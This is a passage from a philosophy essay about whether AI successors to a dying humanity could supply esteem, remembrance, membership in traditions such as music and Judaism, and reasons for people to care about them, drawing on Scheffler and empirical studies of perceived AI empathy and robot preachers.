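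On this account, esteem matters to us only when it comes from someone we regard as competent to judge and free to judge otherwise. A four-year-old who announces that his mother's sonata is the best in the world is free but not competent. When Nero competed in the Greek games, the judges gave him first prize in a chariot race he hadn't finished. They surely knew how to judge a chariot race, but they weren't free to let him lose. (Nero seems to have been delighted, so worthless praise can evidently feel very good.)

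AI heirs may well be competent judges. Chess players already defer to engines, and a player has good reason to be proud when an engine rates her sacrifice as sound, because its evaluation isn't flattery. But the engine evaluates only the move and doesn't think well of her for finding it. Aristotle suggested that people seek honour to assure themselves of their own merit. If that is all they want, an accurate judge that felt nothing would be enough. But people who also want to matter to someone else need a judge who is a person.

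Whether the heirs meet the requirement of freedom depends partly on how the last generation treats them. If people keep AI systems as servants, and think of them that way, they will be in the master's position when the systems praise them. They could improve matters by giving the heirs some independence while there are still people for them to disagree with. Once humans were gone, they could no longer give the heirs orders, so the heirs' verdicts from then on might be worth more than those people lived to hear.

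### Admiration by design

It isn't enough for AI heirs to be free from orders if engineers have already decided what they will admire. Suppose engineers build them to love the quartets of the composer in the last human generation. This looks like a more thorough version of what Nero did, because he controlled his judges' verdicts but they could still think what they liked.

But human taste has outside causes too. Many people who love Bach first heard him at home, at school or in church, before they were old enough to form an opinion of his music. Nobody's admiration would count if people had to choose their tastes from scratch first.

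A better test is whether the admiration depends on the work. If someone slipped a clumsy imitation into the programme under the composer's name, heirs with real musical taste would notice that something was wrong, while heirs with a fixed loyalty to her would applaud as usual. Applause from the loyal heirs would therefore not be evidence that her music was good, even when it was.

Engineers could pass this test and still cheat by shaping the heirs' standards around the composer, so that the heirs thought whatever she did well was the whole point of music. A poet could try the same thing with his daughter by letting her read nobody else. He would usually fail, because parents can't control everything. The daughter reads Emily Dickinson at school and decides that her father's poems are second-rate. If she comes back to them at forty and likes them, he can be pleased. Heirs could develop their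 tastes in a similar way if they knew a lot of other music, argued about it among themselves and could change their minds.

One remaining difference is that parents can't rerun a childhood that turned out badly, but developers can train a hundred versions of a system and keep the one that likes the quartets best. Even if every version formed its taste honestly, the chosen one's enthusiasm would mostly reflect how the developers had picked it. The composer would do better to ask for heirs who love music and then not interfere. They might not like her music, but she never had a guarantee that future humans would like it either.

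### Leaving the party early

Many people want somebody to remember them personally, not just an audience. Scheffler approaches this by asking why few of us hope to outlive all our friends. Part of the answer is selfish. Whoever dies first escapes the grief of losing her friends one by one, because she loses them all at once when she dies.

But he thinks there is also some comfort in dying while we still have relationships for death to interrupt. We can then picture the future by imagining those relationships resuming, with people who remember us and care. He compares this personalised relation to the future with having left a party early. Without it, the future looks more like "a gathering of strangers". He observes that many people seem to feel that being gone really means being forgotten.

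One objection is that death is just as final for people whose friends remember them, and that the friends will soon be dead too. Scheffler replies that it's unclear what is supposed to be wrong with the comfort, since it doesn't rest on a false belief or a mistake in reasoning. People who take comfort in being remembered don't expect to come back to life.

Scheffler thinks that belonging to a nation or community can also provide this comfort, so we don't need children or even acquaintances to have it. Most future members of the group will never have heard of us, but they don't have to remember us. It is enough that we would still be socially at home among them if we were alive then.

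Scheffler doubts that a new species of nonhuman persons could provide this comfort, and a species with no connection to us would indeed be strangers. AI heirs could be quite different. Suppose a widower in the last generation has talked most evenings for thirty years with an AI system that knows his late wife's name, speaks his dialect of Portuguese and disagrees with him about football. He can easily imagine picking up the conversation where they left it. On Scheffler's account, the comfort comes from having friends who will go on existing, remembering and caring. The AI system might do the first two better than any human friend, because it could live longer and remember him more accurately.

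Whether the system could care depends on whether AI systems can value anything. This matters in the widower's case because Scheffler's comfort comes from a relationship that death disrupts. If the system was also talking to thirty thousand other people that evening, and simply closed his file when he died, his death would have disrupted nothing. A complete record of his conversations isn't quite a memory of him either. A friend thinks of him, without meaning to, when she smells his brand of tobacco, and he might prefer a few of those moments to a perfect transcript that nothing ever prompts the system to open.

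Later heirs, who had never met a human, could offer only the comfort that Scheffler finds in nations and communities. If the widower were placed among them two hundred years after his death, and they still spoke Portuguese and complained about referees, he might feel at home fairly quickly. A medieval weaver in modern Manchester would be completely lost, even though the people around him were human. So feeling at home seems to depend much more on language, manners and shared references than on species, which counts against Scheffler's doubt.

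However, the heirs might have little reason to keep our customs once we were gone. They could talk to each other in whatever form was quickest, and they wouldn't need kitchens or chairs. The widower would then find no food at the party, and every conversation would end before he could join it. Scheffler's doubt is convincing about heirs like these, but much less so about heirs who kept our customs because they liked them.

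### How people react when a machine understands them

Psychologists have tested something close to this, though with present-day chatbots and on a small scale. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each then read a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers also varied who they said had written it, so some people read a chatbot's reply believing it came from a person, and others the reverse. In all, 456 people finished the experiment.

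The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a chatbot had written them had the opposite effect. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyses the data and reports how much of the variation in people's ratings each factor explains.

| What participants rated | Who really wrote the reply | Who they thought wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate the reply was | 5.9% | 1.4% |
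| How well they felt understood | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| How heard they felt | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| How connected they felt to the writer | 3.8% | 7.7% |

All these effects are modest. Believing that a machine wrote the reply made little difference to whether people thought it had got their situation right, but much more to whether they felt connected to whoever wrote it. People seem willing to accept that a machine can take in what they said, but reluctant to accept that it is thinking about them.

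Other studies mostly agree. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies and some were told that the replies came from a human. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, mainly when the replies emphasised shared feeling and concern. They thought less of the replies if they suspected that the human had used AI. In the first study, with 725 people, the gap in perceived empathy was a fairly small 0.34 standard deviations. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study with 272 people and a different AI model and found a gap of 0.47. The difference in the replication was clear for shared feeling and concern but not statistically significant for understanding.

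People's judgments of medical advice show a similar split. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable, but no harder to understand, if they thought AI had produced it or helped a human produce it.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). Participants rated advice to somebody facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, naming an AI as the author had no statistically significant effect on any rating. But the researchers had excluded 288 others who couldn't correctly recall what they had been told, so the label may not have been noticeable enough. In the second, with 500 participants and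 a reminder on every page, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5. It also lowered agreement that the author seemed to experience similar emotions, from 3.41 to 3.08, but had no significant effect on ratings of whether the author had detected the person's emotional state. The participants were also judging advice to a stranger, and people may care more about who is listening when they are talking about themselves.

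People also tend to choose humans when they can. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 691 people across four studies repeatedly chose between a human's reply and an AI's. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time on average, but rated the AI replies they received as more empathic. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some of the participants in the research by Rubin and colleagues would wait days or weeks for a human's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

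Wenger and colleagues also found that people felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply. Surprisingly, they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Effort could be a problem for AI heirs as readers. A friend who gives up a weekend to read your novel compliments you just by reading it, but an heir that can read every novel in the British Library in a morning would compliment you only if it chose to go back to yours.

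### From chatbots to heirs

These results may be a poor guide to how the last generation would feel about AI heirs. Participants may have discounted the chatbot's sympathy because they believed, quite reasonably, that it felt none. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes the psychologist Mark Thornton's view that AI's apparent empathy has less to do with artificial intelligence than with collective human intelligence. If he is right, someone who gets a kind reply from a chatbot is benefiting from the many kind things people have written to each other, and can be grateful for it without thinking that anybody is sorry for her. People who had good evidence that their AI heirs really were sorry for them, however, might not discount the sympathy.

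Wenger and colleagues point out, however, that the preference for humans could be part of a general aversion to algorithms, which also shows up when people want advice about dating or moral dilemmas. If so, some of the last generation would go on discounting the heirs' sympathy even if it was real. That would be sad for everyone involved, but the cause would be prejudice rather than a lack in what the heirs had to offer. The experiments can't separate this aversion from doubt that machines have feelings, because nobody could give the participants a machine that they had good reason to think had feelings.

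The participants also hadn't spent decades with the chatbot, and Wenger and colleagues suggest that people might avoid AI less after repeated contact. They had other people in their lives, too, whereas the last generation would have to choose between AI heirs and nobody, and waiting a few weeks would not bring them a human. A reader who prefers human company by 58 to 42 would hardly prefer no company to an AI's.

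But the high ratings for AI replies shouldn't encourage us too much either. When Yin and colleagues varied the writer and the label independently, people felt most heard when a chatbot had written the reply and they thought a person had. Like the effect of Scheffler's drug, that comfort depends on a false belief. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that when people in the same experiment knew who had written to them, they felt about equally heard by the chatbot and the human. That comparison is more useful here, because the composer would also need to know what her listeners were before she could tell whether their applause was what she had wanted.

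## Whether AI systems can take part in human traditions

A composer in the last human generation may want other composers to come after her, as well as listeners. The string quartet has a history that runs from Haydn through Bartók to her, and she might like the next quartet to come from somebody who belongs to that tradition. AI heirs could presumably write quartets, but it is less clear whether they would be continuing the tradition or just producing more music of the same kind.

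### What traditions are for

Scheffler defines traditions as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" beyond the life of any one individual or generation. People die, so nobody can look after what she values for long on her own, but a tradition lets her add her efforts to those of many others. Its members become custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors, which gives them what Scheffler calls a value-based relation to people they will never meet.

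In his essay "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler raises a dilemma. The mere fact that people did something in the past is no reason to do it again. But if we follow a tradition because it embodies good values, those values already give us a reason to act, and the tradition seems unnecessary. He answers with twelve considerations, which appear in the University of Notre Dame's *Scheffler*, a course page with long excerpts from the essay. Some are practical. For example, someone who believes in charity but doesn't know when to give can follow the customs of her tradition. Others are more personal, such as loyalty to grandparents who kept the practice, or the feeling that one stands for the same things as the tradition.

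The last five concern time. We can't go back to last Tuesday as we can go back to our house, so Scheffler describes us as "homeless in time". A man who orders the same coffee in the same café every morning makes a small home in time, because today's visit is like yesterday's and tomorrow's. Traditions do this on a larger scale. A woman who lights candles every Friday evening is doing what people did before she was born and will do after she dies. She has a place in a "custodial chain", and Scheffler thinks this makes her life seem more significant and her death less so.

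Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, doubts that these considerations make it rational to value tradition for its own sake, since other things, such as families, also connect people to the past and future. Scheffler doesn't claim to show that it is rational. Kumar adds that artists often find their forebears in a tradition they were not born into, and that a custodial chain might extend to the whole of humanity. If he is right, heirs need not descend from the people whose values they look after. Finns, for example, took up the tango from Argentina a century ago and have been writing their own tangos ever since.

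### Whether the members must be human

Scheffler may call traditions human practices simply because only humans, and perhaps whales, have kept any. He says human beings devised traditions to satisfy a deep human impulse, but that is a claim about who started them. He also says communities of people must sustain them, but he uses "people" too loosely for us to infer much from that.

The part of the definition about life spans raises a problem, because an AI heir that lasted indefinitely wouldn't need successors to look after what it valued. If a single system celebrated Passover every year for a million years, that would be more like the man's morning coffee than like a tradition. The last humans might not mind having one system look after their values instead of a series of successors, since those values would still outlive them.

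A community of AI heirs would be closer to a tradition if new members had to learn the practice from older ones and sometimes disagreed with them. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes a living tradition as a long argument, partly about what the tradition is for. Thousands of identical copies of one system would probably disagree too little to keep such an argument going.

### What it takes to belong

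Belonging to a tradition plausibly involves five things: existing members have initiated you, you accept the standards of the practice, you have some authority to interpret and revise them, you answer to other members, and you have a stake in how the practice fares.

Modern Druids show why initiation might matter. Enthusiasts founded Druid orders in eighteenth-century Britain, but no line of teachers connected them to the ancient druids. However sincere they were, they were reviving or inventing a practice. Strangers who found our libraries after we were gone would be in a similar position. AI heirs could do better if they learned from a tradition's human members while some were still alive. As Kumar notes, Scheffler thinks members of a tradition see each other as collaborators and come to recognise each other through public rites. Today's language models have learned from a great deal of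 writing about Passover, which is very different from being a guest at a seder.

MacIntyre uses a child who plays chess to illustrate what accepting standards involves. If she plays only to win sweets, she has every reason to cheat when she can get away with it. Once she cares about playing well, cheating would defeat her purpose. An AI system that learned to write sermons because developers rewarded it for pleasing people might be like the child who plays for sweets.

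Not every member of a tradition needs authority. At a Passover meal, the youngest child takes part by asking a set of traditional questions, although she can't rule on anything. But a tradition couldn't survive if none of its members ever gained authority. While humans are alive, AI systems could remain junior members and defer to people on every difficult question. Once humans were gone, some of the systems would have to answer those questions themselves, and others would have to be able to object to the answers.

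Someone can also belong to only part of a tradition. Suppose an atheist has played the organ in his village church every Sunday for forty years. He would be heartbroken if the church closed, and he belongs to its musical tradition as much as anyone does, but he hardly belongs to its religious one. Some AI heirs might similarly belong to only part of a human tradition.

### Tools, archives and imitators

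Most AI systems in religious life today are tools. Christianity Daily describes a December 2025 survey of 594 pastors and ministry staff, in which nearly two-thirds of the leaders who prepare sermons used AI to help write them. The pastor still decides what to say and is responsible for it, and using the software this way doesn't make it a member of the church.

An archive can be essential to a tradition without being a member of it. In the Talmud, Rav Huna suggests that nine people and the ark, the cabinet that holds the Torah scrolls, could make up a prayer quorum of ten. Rav Nachman objects that the ark is not a person.

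Imitators are harder to identify. According to Fortune (2023), a rabbi, Franklin, delivered a sermon and asked his congregation to guess who had written it. They couldn't, and some applauded when he revealed that it was ChatGPT. He told them he was "deathly afraid", though he also said that AI could not yet feel compassion or build a community. The sermon was evidently good enough for a Sabbath service, but we can't tell from one sermon whether its author accepts the reasons in it, since a human who has lost his faith could still write one.

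We learn more from what a system says when nobody has asked it to write something religious. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) quotes David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, on studies in which AI systems encouraged people to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with a pastor, rabbi or imam. Developers may have had reasons for this, such as not wanting to push religion on anyone. Still, someone who had really taken on a religious outlook would probably suggest clergy to a friend in trouble.

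### Whether a golem can complete the quorum

Many traditions are vague about who belongs to them, but Jewish law has rules about who counts towards a minyan, the quorum of ten adult Jews that certain prayers require. In Orthodox congregations all ten must be men. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether one of the ten could be a golem, an artificial man that a sage had made by mystical means. His own ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, was said to have made a golem and then destroyed it for fear that it would destroy the world.

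Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* reproduces, in Hebrew and English, a responsum by Ashkenazi, which is a rabbi's written answer to a legal question. Ashkenazi begins with a story from the Talmud in which the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. He first considers excluding such a golem from a minyan, a prayer quorum, because the Torah speaks of sanctifying God among the children of Israel. But the Talmud also treats a person who brings up an orphan as if she had given birth to him, so Ashkenazi suggests that what righteous people make may count as their offspring.

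Ashkenazi nevertheless concludes that the golem could not complete a quorum. He reasons that Zeira would not have destroyed it if it had been useful in that way. Ashkenazi adds that destroying it wasn't murder, because he reads the prohibition in Genesis as protecting only a person formed inside another person.

This ruling is less of an obstacle to AI heirs than it may appear. It excludes golems because Zeira destroyed one, and birth matters in the argument mainly because it explains why that was not murder. Zeira tried talking to the golem first, and he might have spared it if it had given a thoughtful reply.

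Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, thought the golem's lack of understanding was decisive. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, quotes his reply, which wonders why his father was in any doubt. Under the law as Emden knew it, children and people of unsound mind didn't count towards the quorum, even though they were certainly Jews and killing them was murder. Emden thought the golem understood even less than they did, and ran errands much as a trained dog would. *From Golems to AI*, an article on the Jewish website Chabad.org, reports that some have claimed a golem with intelligence and speech could perhaps count towards the quorum.

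Emden's comparison also shows that someone can belong to the tradition without counting towards the quorum, as children do. AI systems might be members in this weaker sense. Halpern, in *Of Monsters and Minyans*, jokes that a golem that turned up at synagogue could still come to the refreshments after the service, and might even become a dues-paying member.

A writer in Jewish Vues complains that Jewish discussions of AI often begin and end with the golem, and concedes that the analogy may seem strained, since a golem has a body and AI is code. Nevins discusses AI directly in a responsum that the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved by eighteen votes to none. He would let a robot fetch a prayer book for someone who can't move, but a person must perform the ritual itself, because it is that person's sacred obligation. He compares this with an old rule about the food that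 Jews put in place to extend how far they may walk on the Sabbath. They may send the food with an elephant or a monkey, but only after arranging for a person to receive it.

Nevins argues that machines can't appreciate the significance of an action, accept or reject responsibility for it, or feel fear and love. He says they "currently" have no sense of obligation or guilt, so this part of his argument might not apply to future AI heirs. But he also says people can manufacture intelligence but not a soul, and better engineering wouldn't change that.

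### How people respond to robot preachers

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) tested whether people accept machines as religious leaders. They suspected that the job depends less on skill than on credibility, which people earn by taking risks or making sacrifices they would avoid if they didn't believe what they said. For example, someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is more convincing if they eat it. Celibacy may make a priest more credible in a similar way, but it isn't a sacrifice for a robot.

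The researchers' first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. A robot there called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, gives the same 25-minute sermon every time. The researchers surveyed people who had just heard either Mindar or a human priest, paid them 1,000 yen (about $8) and let them donate any amount of it to the temple. They then ran a randomised version at a Taoist temple in Singapore and an experiment online. Cosmos gives some details of the two later studies.

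| Where | Participants | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 398 visitors | Mindar's sermon with a human priest's different one | Robot less credible, smaller donations |
| Singapore | 239 visitors | The same sermon from a robot or a human | Robot less credible, smaller donations |
| Online | 274 American Christians | One written sermon, labelled as the work of a human or an AI | AI less credible |

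The Kyoto study is the weakest of the three because visitors weren't assigned at random and only Mindar's sermon had special effects. A pilot study tested one other explanation and found no evidence that knowing about Mindar made people think the temple was rich or its monks lazy. The Singapore study avoids the main problems by using the same sermon and random assignment. The online experiment suggested that people found the AI less credible partly because they thought it had less of a mind.

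The difference in credibility was modest. In *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations*, robots averaged 3.12 out of 5 and humans averaged 3.51. The questions included whether the preacher was a good religious role model and whether it believed the message of the sermon. Mindar can't revise its sermon or answer an objection to it, and it loses nothing if the temple closes. It is closer to a recording than to a member of the tradition, so an average slightly above the midpoint seems generous.

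We can therefore learn little from these studies about how people would regard AI heirs who had spent decades in a religious community. But the researchers' theory suggests that such heirs might become more credible by making sacrifices. If electricity was scarce and they used part of their share to keep the temple open, people would have some reason to think they were sincere. Even then, people might doubt that going without electricity was a sacrifice for a machine that felt nothing.

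People may also use a machine for religious purposes without accepting it as a religious authority. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that millions of people have used chatbots presented as spiritual guides, or even gods, sometimes to confess their failings. *AI in the House of God* (Perera and Athukorala, 2025) mentions a Texas church that used AI to create a Sunday service. A man who confesses to a chatbot may just want to tell someone, and might strongly object to a chatbot officiating at his wedding.

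### When the last members choose AI successors

Suppose the last human members of a tradition teach AI heirs for thirty years, are satisfied with them and formally hand the tradition over. Whether the tradition survives seems to depend on what kind it is.

Permission matters very little in science. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who took him seriously because of them. Mathematicians can likewise judge a machine's proof by checking it. A sound proof gives everyone a reason to believe the theorem, whatever tradition they belong to, so strangers who had never heard of humanity could do good mathematics.

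But a scientific tradition includes more than true results. After Hardy brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, Ramanujan learned what mathematicians there expected of a proof. Members of a tradition also inherit open problems and a sense of which ones are interesting. If AI heirs ignored all of that and proved theorems no human would have cared about, mathematics would continue, but arguably not as our tradition. A cosmologist who mainly wanted her question answered might not care about the difference, as long as the heirs still worked on it.

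In the arts, the approval of existing members carries more weight. Kabuki actors in Japan hand down famous stage names, often from father to son, but an actor may adopt a talented pupil and pass the name to him. The last actor in such a line could adopt an AI system with a suitable body. His choice would be good evidence that the system could act, since few people would be better judges. Other actors and the audience could still decide that he was wrong. It would be better for the tradition if he left behind several AI actors who would criticise each other.

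Religions often limit what their members can authorise. Pope John Paul II declared in 1994 that the Catholic Church has no authority to ordain women. On that view of ordination, the last living bishop could not make a machine a priest by laying his hands on it, however devout the machine was and however much he wanted a successor. Believers may also think that God decides whose prayers count.

Other religious bodies have procedures for changing their rules. The Conservative movement's law committee voted in 1973 to let congregations count women towards the quorum, and a later committee could in principle disagree with Nevins about machines. Orthodox Jews would probably reject such a ruling, as they rejected the one about women. Conservative Judaism might then survive by its own standards but not by Orthodox ones, and no neutral authority could settle the disagreement.

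Such a decision would deserve more confidence if it were made early, because people with no other possible successors have a strong motive to find the AI heirs qualified. A committee's decision to accept AI members would be more convincing if there were still plenty of young Jews than if its youngest member were eighty.

Kaddish, which mourners say for the dead, requires a quorum of ten. The last Jew to die may want ten others to say it for her. Ashkenazi's ruling would exclude golems from the quorum, but ten AI heirs could perhaps form one on the view that an intelligent, speaking golem might count. She would not know before she died which view was right.

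## Interest, love, valuing and reciprocity as reasons to care about AI heirs

A woman who hopes that ten AI heirs will say Kaddish for her has a reason to care what becomes of them that has little to do with a duty to make the world better. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler describes four such reasons, which he calls reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. All four are attachment-based, meaning they come from what people already love and value. He was writing about human successors, and some of his reasons extend to AI heirs much more easily than others.

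### Attachment and beneficence

Philosophers usually base the case for caring about the future on beneficence, the duty to do good. Hilary Greaves sketches that case in *Book review of Scheffler's "Why worry about future generations?"*. Everyone's welfare counts equally, and on what she calls a fairly conservative estimate, 10¹⁶ people will live after us if humanity doesn't die out early. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million would then mean a billion fewer future lives on average. She considers this roughly as bad as an event that wipes out 10% of the population throughout the next century.

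On this view, AI heirs matter if their lives can go well or badly, whether or not anyone on Earth built, met or liked them.

Scheffler gives beneficence a role too, but thinks some of our strongest reasons don't come from it. Beneficence also often fails to motivate people. The New Statesman (2020) points out that most people go to great lengths to avoid harming others but feel much less pressure to improve others' lives, which is why murder is far rarer than failing to give to life-saving charities. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* that a sense of moral obligation may not be strong or reliable enough to protect humanity, and that our other reasons for caring could help make up for this.

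In the Oxford lectures that became his 2018 book, Scheffler said that attachment requires acquaintance. We can't value a friend we haven't made yet in the way we value our existing friends. Our reasons for caring about unborn people, or about AI heirs that haven't been built, therefore have to come from attachments to things that already exist, such as humanity or music.

Scheffler observes that we can't form ordinary personal relationships with people who will live long after our deaths, but some AI heirs could be different. Someone in the last generation of humans could talk every day to an AI system that would still be running five hundred years later, and could become attached to it as people become attached to anyone they know.

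### Interest

The afterlife conjecture suggests that many activities would lose value without successors. If so, the people who engage in them would lead worse lives, so having successors is in their interest. Scheffler adds that many people want to belong to something larger than themselves. A philosopher, for example, doesn't want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary".

In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) describe several benefits Scheffler has in mind. Medical research connects a scientist to a collective effort, and people who keep up a cultural practice can preserve and enrich what they inherited. Working on something that will outlast them also helps people think more imaginatively about human societies and what they could become.

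AI heirs could provide the connection and the continued heritage for any project they were able to take up. They would do less for people who like to imagine future human societies. A town planner sketching the city of 2300 is thinking about how people might live in it. If only AI systems will live there, she can wonder what sort of city they would like, but that may not be the question that interested her.

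Reasons of interest also give us little cause to care whether the heirs' own lives go well. The cosmologist's life goes better if somebody finishes her work, but a miserable heir might finish it as reliably as a happy one. Greaves makes a similar complaint about the human case. She finds it "somewhat grotesque" to worry about whether future people's existence makes us feel better about our own lives when the happiness of quadrillions of them is at stake.

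Scheffler rejects this selfish reading. He says people have an interest in the survival of later generations partly because those generations already matter to them. Greaves answers that interest then adds nothing to love and valuing as reasons to care. This doesn't seem to follow, because an interest that depends on love can still be a further reason. A man whose wife is seriously ill wants her to get well for her own sake, and also because he knows how empty his life would be without her. He has the second reason only because he loves her.

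This defence works less well for AI heirs. The composer may never have thought about AI systems until she needed listeners. If she wants them to exist only as listeners, "grotesque" seems a fair word for that wish, especially since somebody would have to create persons to fulfil it. Her reason would be more respectable if she also wanted them to have good lives.

Greaves also points out that if there are going to be future people, my life may be better for doing something useful for them, but it doesn't follow that my life is better than it would have been if there were never going to be any. She also doubts that it is healthy to want future people to exist so that they can need us. Both doubts apply more strongly to AI heirs, because nobody has to build them. Similarly, a couple who would be happy without children don't have a reason to have one just because they would enjoy teaching it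 to swim.

### Contribution or attachment

In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) suggests that a large part of the meaning in our lives comes from being attached to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we contribute to it. He contrasts this with Scheffler's main idea, which he takes to be that our lives get meaning from contributing to the well-being of later humans. Many commentators have replied to Scheffler that helping ourselves or the people we already love would be enough to give our lives meaning.

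Metz's view explains some reactions better. A doctor in the last generation who gives up cancer research to look after her patients may contribute as much as before, but she could still find the end of humanity appalling. So could a retired bus driver who never expected future generations to notice him. People can care deeply about something without contributing to it, as lifelong fans of a national cricket team do.

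If contribution is what matters, AI heirs could restore meaning fairly quickly, because the last generation could contribute a lot by teaching the heirs, writing for them and repairing their computers. If Metz is right, none of this would help unless people came to care how the heirs fared. But the work itself might lead people to care, since teachers often become fond of pupils they didn't choose.

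### What love of humanity is love of

Scheffler's case for reasons of love starts from grief. He argues that the end of humanity would shock and sadden people, not only because it would interrupt their projects, and that we don't grieve over things we don't care about. Meijers and Wolters report a further consideration, that people willingly devote their lives to work whose greatest benefits may come only after they die. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim, based on our reactions to different possible futures. The surveys on extinction suggest that some people feel this love more strongly than others.

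AI heirs could be worthy of love without being what people love when they love humanity. Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who described his wish for human life to continue as a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference". *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (Crocker, 2021) relays the passage, in which Bennett says he wants there to be animals descended from members of his own species, not merely animals that fit some general biological or psychological description.

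Danaher asks only that artificial offspring have human-like minds, values and projects, so any beings that fit this description would qualify. Bennett's preference excludes them because it is for something in particular, just as a mother whose son is missing wants him back, not another boy of the same height and temperament.

Wallace, in *Inquiry*, gives a less biological answer. He thinks we love humanity in an enriched sense, as a species that has sustained complex cultural and personal meanings over its history. He compares this with Johann Frick's view that humanity's value includes its traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Wallace adds that reasons of love aren't directly about individual future people, so someone can love humanity without loving anyone who will be born in 2400.

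On this reading, AI heirs and estranged humans would each continue part of what we love. Suppose the families of a fishing village move to the city and within two generations forget the boats and the songs. The village is gone, although its descendants are thriving. In another village, newcomers buy the houses, learn fishing from the old people and keep up the midsummer regatta. Most visitors would say this village is still there, though some of the old families might disagree. The comparison favours AI heirs, perhaps too much, because the newcomers are human and villages have always absorbed outsiders.

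Wallace also gives a reason to think that biology matters. Nearly all meaningful human activities depend in some way on our biological limits, and he worries that changing those limits too drastically would make the activities lose their value. Nobody admires a forklift for lifting 200 kilos, and AI heirs that ran marathons in twenty minutes would hardly be continuing the sport. They could invent sports around their own limits, but those sports would have new meanings, not the ones we love.

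Even so, love of humanity could give people reasons to care about AI heirs. A widow may look after her late husband's dog, though she never wanted one, because he was fond of it. If the heirs carried on much of what humanity cared about, people might want them to do well for humanity's sake. They might also come to love the heirs directly, as the widow may come to love the dog, but the heirs would not replace humanity, just as the dog does not replace her husband.

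Greaves objects that appeals to love describe our concern without justifying it. Saying that people love humanity is nearly the same as saying that its destruction would distress them, and we can still ask why they should love it. One reply is that attachments often do justify our actions. If someone asks why I am visiting Maria in hospital, "she's my friend" is a good answer, even though it is also a fact about my psychology.

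That reply assumes that the friendship is worth having, but a gangster's loyalty to his boss may justify very little. Scheffler's argument similarly depends on humanity being worth loving. According to Meijers and Wolters, he recognises weaker reasons to protect humanity that don't depend on attachment, but they doubt that anybody can explain, without appealing to morality, why we are right to value humanity.

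The objection is more serious for AI heirs. Greaves grants that it can be useful to show people that they already care about future generations, but many people don't already care about AI heirs. They may have some indirect reason to care if the heirs would look after things they love. Otherwise, Scheffler's four reasons give them little reason to care, whereas beneficence would still give them one if the heirs could be happy.

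### Whether the chain of generations must be familiar

The 2018 book also contains a statement that seems to exclude AI heirs. Scheffler prefers to speak of future generations and not just future people, because we think of those people as coming in order, with each generation producing the next "in the familiar way". He concludes that, insofar as we care about humanity's survival, we want "the causal and temporal chain of generations" to continue.

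He isn't talking about anyone's own family tree. As Crocker reports, Scheffler denies that any particular line of descent is important, and he calls it reductionist to see our successors solely in terms of biological descent. But he does say that they must be human beings, causally related in familiar ways to those before and after them. AI heirs would come after us, and we would cause them to exist, but they wouldn't be human and the causal link would be very unfamiliar. (A digital copy of a particular human mind would be a harder case.)

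Crocker thinks Scheffler is right to look for reasons beyond beneficence but ties them too closely to human generations. Each of Crocker's examples changes the link to us in a different way.

| Who comes after us | Human? | Do they take up our culture? | What Crocker concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans cloned from Egyptian mummies or much older bones | Yes | Not stated | We should love them as members of our species |
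| Descendants of people kidnapped by aliens, brought up knowing nothing of earth | Yes | No | Beneficence and perhaps love remain, but not interest, valuing or reciprocity |
| Aliens who crash on earth as humanity is dying out | No | Yes | The last humans might regret extinction, but less than if their culture were ending too |

The clones show that an unusual origin needn't matter. In vitro fertilisation was unfamiliar in 1978, and hardly anyone now thinks that people conceived that way have broken the chain of generations. But the clones are human, so they add little to the case for AI heirs.

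The aliens are a better comparison. They arrive when the youngest humans are in their seventies, learn everything they can about the earth, and soon argue with humans about whether Hamlet was truly mad. One of them helps a man called Bob add to his beer bottle cap collection, which Bob would plausibly find cheering.

However, Crocker's aliens have a connection to us, because the last humans teach them. Parents usually both produce and teach their children, so it is hard to tell which link we care about. Adoptive parents teach children they didn't produce, and those children are no less their successors. If the aliens landed a century after the last human died and learned everything from libraries, human culture might continue just as well, but Bob would probably find this less comforting. So Crocker's story suggests that a link through teaching could provide much of what we care about in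 having successors, and AI heirs who grew up among humans would have that link.

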